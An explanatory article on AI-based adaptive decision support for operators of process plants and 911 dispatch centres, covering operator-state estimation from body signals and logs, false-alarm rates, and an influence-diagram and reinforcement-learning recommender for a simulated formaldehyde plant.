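# AI-based adaptive decision support for operators in emergencies: how it works, what it improves and the risk of over-reliance

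## What adaptive decision support is and why emergencies call for it

Adaptive decision support is software that advises the operators of complex systems, such as chemical plants, power stations and emergency dispatch rooms, and changes its advice as conditions change. The operator monitors and controls the system or directs the response, and still makes the final decision. The software adapts to the state of the emergency, such as which equipment has failed or how fast a pressure is falling. More ambitious designs also try to estimate how busy, tired or confused the operator is, and adapt to that too. The field belongs mainly to human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, and has recently adopted a good deal of machine learning. Adaptive support could help when one person has too much to do. Its main danger is over-reliance, which occurs when an operator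 relies on the advice more than its reliability in that situation warrants.

### An operator in an alarm flood

In a modern process plant, automatic controllers adjust valves and motors while conditions stay within expected limits. The operator monitors instrument readings on screens. When a value crosses a threshold, an alarm appears, and the operator has to find the cause and choose a remedy. According to *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), this requires combining many readings, allowing for outside factors such as the weather, and predicting where each possible action would lead. The paper's test bed is a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has six sections and 80 alarms of differing priority, plus nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem.

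In one of their scenarios, the main nitrogen supply to a tank fails and the pressure starts to drop. The operator has to switch to a backup supply and, because the backup starts slowly, also adjust a pump's power to slow the pressure loss. Neither action is hard by itself, but it is hard to recognize that both are necessary and do them in time while still monitoring the rest of the plant.

A single fault can disturb many measurements at once, and each may raise its own alarm. The result can be an alarm flood, a burst of alarms that arrives faster than the operator can handle. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), O'Hara and Higgins (2020) list the volume of alarms after a plant upset among the major challenges for nuclear operators. They judge that the improvements made after the Three Mile Island accident did not do enough to address it. One remedy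 is alarm processing, in which software compares related sensors to remove false signals, then applies rules to drop nuisance and redundant alarms and identify the important ones. This shortens the list of alarms, but the operator still has to use it to diagnose the problem and plan a response.

Operators have traditionally relied on written procedures, which tell them which readings to check and which actions to take, in which order. Some procedures are out of date, too long or badly laid out. Mietkiewicz and colleagues connect shortcomings in procedures, and in how operators used them, with major accidents such as the explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform and at the Longford gas plant. Better editing would fix some of these problems, but the emergency would still keep changing while the operator reads. Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kang and Lee, who argue that emergency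 operating procedures often fail to adapt to a changing situation, which adds to the operator's mental work and the chance of error.

Another scenario from the formaldehyde plant shows how this happens. Automatic temperature control fails in the heat recovery section, and the operator tries unsuccessfully to correct it by changing the flow of cooling water. The supervisor explains that nobody can fix the fault from the control room, and a field operator goes out to the equipment. The control room operator's job is now to keep the reactor from overheating until the field operator finishes the repair, and a list of steps for correcting the original fault gives little help with that.

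### Decision support, and what makes it adaptive

Decision support is software that diagnoses, prioritises or recommends while a person makes the decision. According to O'Hara and Higgins, such aids in the nuclear industry assess the condition of the plant and typically do not operate its controls. One aid they describe identifies severe accidents and recommends ways to limit the damage.

How much a machine does is its degree of automation, a term that O'Hara and Higgins take from the psychologist Christopher Wickens. It combines two things. One is how far the machine goes along the chain of tasks that make up an operator's work: monitoring the plant, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. The other is how much of each task it takes over. Software that only filters alarms has a low degree of automation. Software that picks a remedy and applies it, leaving the operator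 to intervene if necessary, has a high one. For nuclear plants O'Hara and Higgins use a scale of five levels:

| Level | What the automation does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Nothing | Everything |
| Shared operation | Some tasks | The other tasks |
| Operation by consent | Acts when the operator directs it to | Monitors closely and approves actions |
| Operation by exception | Acts by itself except in specified situations | Approves critical decisions and may intervene |
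| Autonomous operation | Everything | Monitors, and steps in as a backup where possible |

Designers usually choose a level of automation once, and the system stays there. O'Hara and Higgins define adaptive automation, by contrast, as "the dynamic, real-time change in the degree of automation" in response to events, plant conditions or the state of the operator. Such a system needs at least two configurations, each a defined division of labour between crew and machine, and a trigger, the condition that makes it switch from one to another. The switch can change who does a task, when the task comes up, how the machine communicates or what information it presents. The last three matter most for software that only gives advice.

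Adaptive support changes its content, timing or strength by itself, while adaptable support leaves those changes to the operator. For example, a suggested priority for a call is adaptable support if the dispatcher presses a key to see it, but adaptive support if it appears because calls are piling up. O'Hara and Higgins call both adaptive and treat the operator's command as one trigger among several. Other researchers keep the terms separate, which is useful in practice because asking for help takes effort, and operators need help most when they have little effort to spare. Automatic changes spare operators this effort, but can distract or disorient them.

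An adaptive decision aid can respond to the plant, for example by changing its recommendation as a tank loses pressure, or to the operator, for example by cutting its message to one line when the operator seems overloaded. Plenty of diagnostic software already responds to the plant in some form. Aids that respond to the operator are harder to build, and in 2020 O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive systems of any kind in nuclear power.

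The examples they did find rely heavily on the operator to choose the level of automation. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the operator sets the control system to manual, semi-automatic or automatic. If the system detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor, it returns to manual, so the operator loses the automated help when an emergency begins. The French utility Électricité de France built a prototype called FITNESS that also let operators decide how much of a procedure to automate.

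### Four steps in a loop

A fully adaptive aid would repeat four steps. In the nitrogen failure, it first estimates the operator's state, perhaps from heart rate, eye movements or the fact that the last three alarms have gone unanswered for longer than usual. It then diagnoses that the tank is losing pressure, most likely because of the main nitrogen supply. Next it chooses how to help. It might show the diagnosis and leave the rest to the operator, recommend the backup supply immediately, or hold back all minor alarms for two minutes. Finally, it observes whether the operator acts correctly, wrongly or not at all, and whether the pressure recovers, and uses this as evidence in the next cycle.

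Many systems called adaptive support have only part of this loop, most often the diagnosis and the recommendation. The parts can also fail separately. For example, an aid may correctly estimate that the operator is overwhelmed but misdiagnose the plant's condition. Its advice will then be well timed but wrong, and the operator will be too overwhelmed to check it.

### Where the idea came from

For a long time, designers permanently assigned each task to either a person or a machine. A common tool was the "Fitts list", named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, whose 1951 report set out what people do better and what machines do better. Designers gave each task to whichever was better at it. O'Hara and Higgins consider such lists too simple and soon outdated. Worse, some designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the remaining tasks, which did not necessarily add up to a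 sensible job.

The alternative is to let the division of decisions between person and computer shift during the work, an idea that goes back at least to the 1970s and William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois. *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* (Rouse, 1976) contains the central idea in its title, that responsibility for a decision can move between person and machine. The first applications were in aviation. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976), a progress report to NASA, covered pilots' decisions under various degrees of automation and included a chapter on approaches to adaptive computer aiding.

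Interest in adaptive support grew as the drawbacks of fixed automation became clear. By the early 1980s researchers had begun to describe how people who mostly monitor a machine become less alert, lose track of what it is doing, and gradually lose their manual skills. The standard example is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised crew had to fly by hand in a situation they never understood.

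In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who did much to define the field, worked with colleagues on the question of when a machine should step in and what evidence it should act on. Mark Scerbo, also a psychologist, wrote an early theoretical overview in 1996 and later took part in experiments that used brain signals to switch a task between person and machine.

Researchers hoped to keep operators engaged, alert and in practice by having the machine do less in quiet periods, and to relieve them by having it do more when demands rose. O'Hara and Higgins list the expected benefits: better task performance, better awareness of the situation, workload that is neither too high nor too low, and quicker detection of failures in the automation itself. But because demands are high in an emergency, the operator does the least of the work, and has the least time to check the machine, when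 a wrong recommendation would do the most harm. Whether the engagement built up in quiet periods carries over to emergencies has to be tested by experiment.

### Workload, awareness, trust and error

Workload is the demand that a task makes on an operator relative to the operator's capacity. The nitrogen failure may be routine for an operator with twenty years' experience but overwhelming for a trainee who faces the same alarms. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator with full awareness sees the pressure reading, realises that the nitrogen supply has failed and expects the tank to reach its limit in four minutes. An operator who sees only the reading has partial awareness. Low workload does not guarantee good awareness, because an operator who does very little may not notice much.

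Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a dispatcher may distrust a translation tool but still rely on it because no interpreter is free. O'Hara and Higgins call trust well calibrated when the operator's opinion of the automation matches its real reliability. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, as when an operator keeps following a diagnostic tool after a sensor fault has made its output worthless. Too little leads to under-reliance, as when an operator who remembers last year's false alarms dismisses a correct warning. Calibration is hard because an aid may be reliable for common faults and poor for rare ones, so a single level of trust will be wrong for one or the other.

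Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a call taker reads "fall at home" in an automatic summary and therefore does not ask whether the caller has chest pain. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an operator switches to the backup supply because the software reports a faulty nitrogen valve, but the real fault is in the pressure gauge. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning, as when a tank loses pressure and the operator does nothing because no alarm appears, although the screen shows the falling value.

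Complacency is closely related. An operator is complacent when they check an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 is partly an example. The pilots believed that the autothrottle was controlling their airspeed, but it was in a mode that did not do so, and they did not monitor the speed properly. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died. Real accidents seldom fit a single category, and confusion over a complex design, which is often a factor, also played a large part in this one.

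### Three ways to measure workload and awareness

Experiments on decision support need numbers for workload and awareness. Three instruments supply many of them.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. After a task, the operator rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went, where a higher score means a worse result. In the original version, the operator also compares the items in all fifteen possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. These choices determine how much each item counts in the overall score. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, so ratings of 80, 10, 90, 70, 60 and 40 would give a workload of about 58.

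The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to judge their own awareness. The usual form has ten items, each with a rating from 1 to 7, in three groups: the demand that the situation made on attention (D), the supply of attention that the operator had available (S), and the operator's understanding of the situation (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

An operator with 12 points for understanding, 18 for demand and 20 for supply scores 12 − (18 − 20) = 14. The method is inexpensive and does not interrupt the task. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, so an operator who missed a falling pressure may feel well informed and give a high rating.

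The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests operators' awareness rather than asking them to rate it. The experimenter asks questions such as "Is the tank pressure rising or falling?" during the task, while all the displays are still running. A signal precedes each question, which the operator accepts when ready. A long delay before accepting suggests high workload. The time from hearing the question to answering it correctly reflects awareness, because someone who knows the answer, or knows where to look, replies sooner. The questions add a little work and may draw attention to a reading that the operator would otherwise have ignored.

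SART and SPAM can give conflicting results for the same operator, so a finding that an aid improved or reduced awareness depends partly on which measure the experimenters used.

### What emergency centres use today

American emergency dispatch centres, which answer 911 calls, are taking up AI quickly. In December, Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, in which 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to cover the same survey, and credits it to APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to such centres. The two-thirds in that headline presumably includes centres that have only begun to look into AI, and even the 42% combines daily use with evaluation.

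The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. Staff shortages may help explain that choice. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey of 1,379 staff in which 74% reported open positions, 58% reported difficulty hiring, and burnout was the top staffing concern.

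Government sources describe largely the same uses of AI in these centres. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists the uses of AI in 911 centres as triage, transcription, translation and reducing non-emergency calls. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processes up to 40% of the calls on administrative lines, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). This may well lighten call takers' workload, but it removes work regardless of the state they are in.

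The closest thing to a trigger in these accounts is software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that detects keywords in a call and alerts a supervisor, who can listen in live. It responds to what people say on the line and does not estimate whether the call taker is coping.

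## Estimating the operator's state from body signals and behaviour

To judge whether an operator is coping, a system has to estimate states it cannot observe directly, such as workload. It can use signals from the eyes, brain, heart, skin and voice, as well as behaviour such as which screens the operator opens and how quickly they answer alarms. All of these measurements also change for reasons unrelated to workload, and the most informative sensors tend to be the hardest to wear through a shift.

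### What each signal tracks

The pupil widens with mental effort and emotional arousal. It usually reacts much more strongly to light, so looking from a dark screen to a bright one can cause a change that resembles a change in workload. Eye-tracking glasses also record fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. A long fixation may mean careful reading or confusion. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, warn that operators may find eye trackers and brain-sensing caps intrusive and unsuitable for daily use. A camera on the console would avoid the need to wear anything. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) explores this option, using video to track how people's faces move while they handle several tasks.

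Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands, and harder mental work typically brings more slow "theta" activity at the front of the head and less "alpha" activity. Blinks and tense jaw muscles also produce voltages, which researchers have to filter out. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) reports that the study's wet electrodes often took longer to fit than any other sensor and that movement easily corrupts the signal. Such interference is a much bigger problem with an operator who walks between consoles and talks on the radio than with a seated volunteer in a laboratory.

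Heart rate rises with stress, but also with climbing stairs or drinking coffee. Many researchers prefer heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which usually falls under sustained effort. According to the review *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, this measure has distinguished pilots' mental load during demanding manoeuvres such as turns, but motion, equipment and the cockpit still limit its use in real flight. Operators can easily wear a watch or chest strap on shift, so the main difficulty is interpreting the signal.

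**Skin.** Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and people sweat more in a warm room or when they are aroused, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. Skin temperature changes more slowly and is just as sensitive to the surroundings. Wristbands can measure both conductance and temperature.

Skin conductance and pulse can also give conflicting signs of arousal. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people who ran the simulated formaldehyde plant with and without AI advice. The group with advice had higher skin conductance, which suggests more arousal, but a lower pulse, which suggests less. Abbas and colleagues suggest that reduced activity in the parasympathetic nervous system could explain the lower pulse. This is doubtful, because reduced activity in that system normally raises the pulse.

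**Speech.** People under load may speak faster, pause in odd places or raise their pitch, but they also do so when the room is noisy or the caller is shouting. Dispatchers already wear headsets, so recording them adds no burden, but a lone plant operator may not speak for an hour. Amazu and colleagues describe a study by Braarud and others at the Halden research facility in Norway, which combined speech with alarms and operators' use of the interface. The best methods classified workload correctly 61% of the time for crews and about 72% for a single operator. The most useful inputs were the number of alarms and the amount of interaction with the system.

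A control system can log every click, opened screen and acknowledged alarm without any sensor on the operator. But these logs reflect the plant's condition as well as the operator's, since a bad fault produces more alarms and more clicks whoever is on duty. They also don't capture thinking, so an operator who is working out the cause of a fault and one who has frozen may both leave a minute with no entries.

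### How a classifier turns signals into an estimate

A classifier is software that assigns each stretch of data to a category, such as "coping" or "overloaded". To build one, researchers record people in labelled sessions, for instance an easy task and a hard one. They cut the recordings into short windows, often about a minute long, and calculate features for each window, such as average pulse or the number of saccades. An algorithm searches for the combination of features that best separates windows with different labels.

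Body signals differ between people, so researchers usually compare each person with their own baseline. Abbas and colleagues divide each eye measurement by its value before the first critical alarm. If an operator's pupil diameter averages 3.5 mm before the alarm and 4.2 mm during it, the feature is 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2, a 20% increase. This removes stable differences between people, but it does not help if the operator arrived tired or anxious, because the baseline then already includes the tiredness or anxiety that the system should detect.

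Researchers then need to test the classifier on data they did not use to build it. If they shuffle all the windows and hold back a random fifth, the same people appear in the training and test sets. Pulse and skin conductance differ enough between people that the classifier may partly recognise individuals instead of their workload. A stricter method trains on everyone except one person, tests on that person and repeats this for each participant. When a new operator starts at a plant with such a system, the classifier will likewise have been trained without their data, unless the plant first collects labelled sessions from them.

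*Synheart Capacity* (2026) applied the stricter test to an existing dataset of 21 people with wearable sensors. Its model achieved 70.0% balanced accuracy in detecting stress in people it had not been trained on. Balanced accuracy gives each category equal weight, so guessing between two categories scores 50%. The best earlier model tested this way scored 42.5%. The paper excludes some other published results because data from the same people appeared in both training and testing.

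### Why the labels are uncertain

No reference instrument exists for workload, so the labels come from substitutes, one of which is task difficulty. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), a study of 11 people, labelled sessions "easy" or "hard" and acknowledges that these labels describe the task and not how much load the participants felt. A participant who found the hard task easy would therefore be labelled as highly loaded, and a classifier that correctly detected their low load would be marked wrong. The study also collected NASA-TLX ratings but did not analyse how they related to the model's output.

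Self-ratings are an alternative, but *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* lists their problems: people give too much weight to the last few minutes, use the scale differently, and give one number for a period in which their workload rose and fell. A third option is to label people who failed the task as overloaded. But people also fail because they misunderstood the fault, and some succeed while close to their limit.

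Errors in the labels of an operator's state make a detector's measured accuracy less reliable. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect detector will appear to be 90% accurate, and a detector that scores higher is reproducing some of the errors.

### Predicting situation awareness from six sensors

Smith and colleagues tried to estimate how well people understood their situation, which is harder than detecting workload. Their 31 participants, seven of whom had flown aircraft, used a simplified flight simulator for 24 minutes. They had to watch dials, take over when the autopilot failed, change radio frequencies and keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Six instruments recorded EEG, eye movements, heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and blood oxygen in the front of the brain, the last by shining near-infrared light through the forehead.

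The simulator stopped twelve times, and the screen went blank each time. At each stop, the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. Questions might cover whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank was filling (comprehension) or whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds (projection). Smith and colleagues adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged them over three successive stops, because six yes-or-no answers per level give a noisy measure.

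The results are reported as Q², the share of the variation in unseen scores that the model predicts. Q² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

| Sensors used | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, one model each, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
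| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

EEG and eye tracking together did about as well as the full set of sensors, but these are the two sensors that Amazu and colleagues consider hard to use on shift. To check that the signal was real, Smith and colleagues rebuilt the models 50 times with the awareness scores shuffled. None of the shuffled models did as well as the real ones.

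Even so, the figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every fold of the test included every participant, so the models had been trained on other data from each person they were tested on. Neighbouring scores also overlap, because each one averages the answers from three stops. Smith and colleagues did reject candidate models whose performance fell too far when a participant was left out of training, but the published figures do not come from tests on people new to the models. They doubt that the models are ready for real-time use, and nobody knows how accurate such estimates would have to be before adapting decision support to them helped.

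### Predicting mistakes from the control system's logs

Amazu and colleagues tested whether logs alone, without body sensors, could predict whether an operator would handle an alarm correctly. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran three fault scenarios in the formaldehyde plant, and the analysis included 87 of them. The model's inputs included the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, how many screens they opened, how long they took to respond, which scenario was running and what kind of support they had.

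The better of the two main models was a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one event depends on others. It classified 89.5% of runs correctly. In an average test set of 82 runs, about 23 ended in error. The model caught 18 of these, missed five and raised between three and four false alerts. Its recall, the share of errors it caught, was 77.8%, and its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 83.8%.

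These numbers are less impressive when compared with simple rules. Always predicting success would be right 72% of the time, the share of runs that succeeded. Predicting failure in the alarm-flood scenario and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time, judging by the model's success estimates for each scenario. Watching the operator's behaviour therefore improves accuracy by perhaps seven or eight percentage points over knowing only which fault has occurred.

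Another problem is that several inputs are totals for the whole run, which a live system would not have until the run ended. In the alarm-flood scenario, an error means that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm, and that alarm presumably adds to the alarm count that the model uses to predict the error. The random splits could also place different runs by the same person in both the training and test sets. A fair test of live prediction would use only the first few minutes of each run, from people who were not in the training data.

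Two findings are still useful for designers. Reaction time, the delay before the operator's first control action, did not help to predict errors. The accuracy of a simpler statistical model based on the logs fell from 86% to 84% when Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers on workload and awareness.

### A hidden Markov model of operator failure

A hidden Markov model uses the order of events, which totals for a whole run ignore. It assumes that at each moment the operator and plant are in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and that each state makes some observations more likely than others. The model has two main sets of probabilities. Transition probabilities, P(qₜ | qₜ₋₁), give the chance of moving from the previous state to the present one. Emission probabilities, P(xₜ | qₜ), give the chance of seeing the data xₜ if the present state is qₜ.

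Suppose the operator can be in only two states, coping and failing, and the model updates once a minute. A coping operator has a 2% chance of starting to fail in the next minute, and a failing operator has a 95% chance of continuing to fail. Three or more alarms go unanswered in 10% of the minutes when the operator is coping and in 60% of the minutes when the operator is failing. At the start, the probability that the operator is failing is 5%.

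Before looking at the new data, the model predicts that the probability of failing is now 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0665. Then three alarms go unanswered. The model weights each state by how well it explains this:

P(failing) = (0.0665 × 0.6) / (0.0665 × 0.6 + 0.9335 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

A second minute like this raises the probability to about 72%, and a third to 93%, so several bad minutes in a row are strong evidence even though one is inconclusive.

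Abbas and colleagues fitted a larger version, with three hidden states and a prediction every second, to recordings from their 47 participants. Its inputs are plant readings, alarm records and the operator's actions at the interface, such as opening a procedure or switching a valve to manual. A standard statistical method compresses these inputs into four numbers. The states have no assigned meaning at the start, so Abbas and colleagues compared them with a list of participants who had failed, for example by letting the reactor overheat. They found that one state appeared only in failed runs. In the alarm-flood scenario, they report 95.8% accuracy in predicting failure, and in their examples this state appears well before the failure.

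The 95.8% accuracy is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues do not describe a separate test set. They combined all participants' recordings into one file for the model. If they used the same recordings to fit the model, choose its settings, identify the failure state and calculate the accuracy, the figure shows how well the model describes these participants, and accuracy could be much lower for new ones.

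It is also unclear whether the model detects anything about the operator. One definition of failure is that the reactor overheats, and the inputs include plant readings and alarms that change as it heats up. A model that used only plant data to project the plant's condition forward might do nearly as well. Abbas and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two, which would settle the question. They say they have not yet studied how the predicted failures relate to workload and awareness.

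Abbas and colleagues fitted the model to recordings after the runs, so it did not affect the support that participants received. They propose that a future version could warn the operator, inform a supervisor or offer to automate part of the recovery, but they leave the live trial to later work.

Training may be an easier place to start, since an error there harms nobody. *HMM-based models of control room operator's cognition during process abnormalities* (2022) fitted hidden Markov models to eye-tracking data from 10 participants over 486 tasks. It measures a trainee's progress by how close their model's transition and emission probabilities are to those of expert operators.

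### Trials with people at work

Most of these participants were students in simulators. Studies published in 2026 have begun to move closer to real work, but they mostly record data without adapting anything.

*Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* describes a study in which military physicians, nurses, respiratory therapists and paramedics wore chest straps during simulated medical evacuations. The straps recorded movement and the time between heartbeats. Measuring both makes sense for people who lift and turn patients, because a system can use the movement data to allow for the effect of movement on their pulse.

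*Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* followed 52 hospital nurses in Taiwan who wore a consumer wristband for 90 days in a row, so wearing a sensor on shift is feasible. But the device's stress score rose with the number of steps a nurse took, and was lower for night shifts. The researchers suggest that step count may indicate workload, and call the night-shift result counterintuitive. A simpler explanation is that the score partly measures walking. If so, an overwhelmed dispatcher who is sitting still could score lower than a less stressed colleague who is walking around.

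Aviation studies have moved into real aircraft. For *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) recorded student pilots' heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement in flight. Skin conductance and temperature rose steadily across flights, and the students reported more exhaustion afterwards. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a sign of accumulating fatigue, which is plausible, but a warming cockpit would also raise both skin measures.

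### Why most overload alerts would be false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts, because overload is rare. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better than most of the results above, would raise an alert in 90% of overloaded minutes and stay silent in 90% of the others. If the operator were overloaded in 2% of minutes, about 84% of its alerts would be false.

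In 10,000 minutes, 200 are overloaded, and the detector catches 180 of them. The other 9,800 are normal, and it raises false alerts in 980. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 0.16.

About five alerts in six are false. In a twelve-hour shift, the operator would be overloaded for about 14 minutes, and the detector would raise about 84 alerts, 71 of them false. An aid that hid minor alarms for two minutes after each alert would hide them for roughly two hours per shift while the operator was not overloaded.

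The same problem affects the model of Amazu and colleagues. Its precision of 83.8% depends on 28% of its test runs having ended in error. If only 2% did, which might be closer to the rate in a well-run plant, about 21% of the same model's alerts would be right.

Raising specificity helps most. With 99% specificity and the same sensitivity, about 65% of alerts would be correct. Requiring two alerts in a row would help nearly as much if errors in successive minutes were independent, but they often are not, because a hot room or a loose electrode causes errors for more than a minute. Waiting for a second alert also delays help when the operator needs it.

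Using the detector only when the plant is already in trouble is more promising. If operators are overloaded in 40% of the minutes of an alarm flood, about 86% of the original detector's alerts during floods would be correct. Outside floods, an alert is weak evidence of overload, so a system that acts on every alert should take only actions that do little harm when the alert is wrong, such as moving the most urgent alarm to the top of the list.

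## Diagnosing the emergency and choosing the advice

To help an overloaded operator, the system must work out what has gone wrong in the plant and what to do about it. For the simulated formaldehyde plant, Mietkiewicz and colleagues built a system that does this with two models. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that covers the plant, the possible actions and their costs. It identifies the fault and chooses a course of action. The second is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learned by trial and error in the simulator. It supplies an exact number, such as a flow rate, when the action needs one.

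### From a conflicting reading to a fault

The diagram has a node for each relevant fact, such as the nitrogen flow, the tank pressure or whether automatic control is on. Links between the nodes carry conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a low flow when automatic control is on and working. Automatic control normally keeps the nitrogen flow between about 3.9 and 4 cubic metres per hour. If automatic control is on but the flow is much lower, the two observations conflict.

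A formula measures the misfit. For observations ε₁ to εₙ,

conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, …, εₙ) ].

The numerator is the probability of seeing all the observations if they were unrelated, and the denominator is the probability of seeing them together according to the model. In a healthy plant the readings tend to be consistent with each other, so the denominator is larger and the result is negative. A positive result indicates a conflict. The system then adds a possible fault to the observations and recalculates. If the result drops below zero, that fault explains the conflict.

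Suppose, using invented numbers, that automatic control is on 90% of the time, the flow is low 5% of the time, and both are true 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.5, so there is a conflict. Suppose also that automatic control has a fault 1% of the time, and that the fault occurs with both observations 0.8% of the time. With the fault included, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.008 ≈ 0.056 and its logarithm is about −2.9, so there is no longer a conflict. The observations raise the probability of this fault from 1% to 0.8% / 1% = 80%.

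Most of the probabilities in the real diagram come from physical equations, which helps because plants have few records of past emergencies. For example, the tank pressure depends on the mass of gas and the volume it fills. Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided each quantity into intervals, took 25 values from each interval of mass and volume, and calculated how often the resulting pressure fell into each of its intervals. Where they had no equation, they used assumed probabilities or logical rules, which they plan to revise.

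### Choosing the action with the highest expected utility

The diagram next compares the possible actions. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σₕ U(a, h) P(h | evidence),

where h stands for each possible state of affairs, U(a, h) is the value of taking the action in that state, and P(h | evidence) is the probability of the state given the observations. Values are mostly negative because they represent costs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million.

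The table continues the example, again with invented numbers. Utilities are in thousands of dollars. At first there is an 80% chance that automatic control has failed and a 20% chance that the main nitrogen supply has failed. The last column shows what happens if new evidence changes these probabilities to 10% and 90%.

| Action | Utility if control has failed | Utility if supply has failed | EU at 80% / 20% | EU at 10% / 90% |
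|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave automatic control on | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Set the nitrogen flow by hand | −2 | −90 | −19.6 | −81.2 |
| Switch to the backup supply | −25 | −5 | −21 | −7 |

At first, setting the flow by hand is narrowly the best choice. If the probability of a supply failure were 22% instead of 20%, the backup supply would be better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a display that shows the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps, but they don't mention it showing how close the second-best action came. A narrow choice therefore looks the same as an obvious one, although showing operators the odds might not help them.

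The state h can also be an event that the action may prevent. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a low-pressure alarm and a choice of nitrogen flows. More nitrogen makes the alarm less likely, so the diagram has to calculate the alarm's probability separately for each flow.

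The diagram is "dynamic" because it repeats this calculation over ten one-minute steps. The pressure it predicts for one minute becomes the starting point for the next. It can therefore warn of an event up to ten minutes ahead, and choose an action that has a drawback now but prevents worse damage later. An error in the first minute's prediction also carries over into the other nine.

### Checking the exact setting

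In the first scenario, automatic control of the tank pressure fails and the nitrogen flow drops. The diagram recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. It gives a range because it works with intervals, but the operator has to enter a single number, so the learning agent proposes 5.6.

The system has several such agents, each trained for a particular problem, and the diagram activates the relevant one when it detects an abnormality. According to Abbas and colleagues, the agent's inputs are the current and recent plant readings and the control actions that went with them. During training, its reward after each action is

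r = −Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ,target|,

where yᵢ is a plant reading and yᵢ,target is its target. If one reading is 3 units from its target and another is 2 units away, the reward is −5. The agent learns to choose settings that bring the readings back to their targets and keep them there. Its training method, called TD3, keeps two estimates of how good each action is and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too optimistic.

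The agent is a neural network, and its reasons are hard to inspect. Its proposal therefore has to pass a check before the operator sees it:

1. The diagram calculates the best interval, I.
2. The agent proposes a value, a.
3. If a is inside I, the operator sees a.
4. If a is outside I, the operator sees I.

Since 5.6 is between 4 and 7, the operator sees 5.6. If the agent had proposed 8.2, the operator would see only "4 to 7". The system does not round 8.2 down to 7. This is sensible, because a proposal outside the interval suggests that the agent's assessment of the situation is wrong, and 7 could also be too high.

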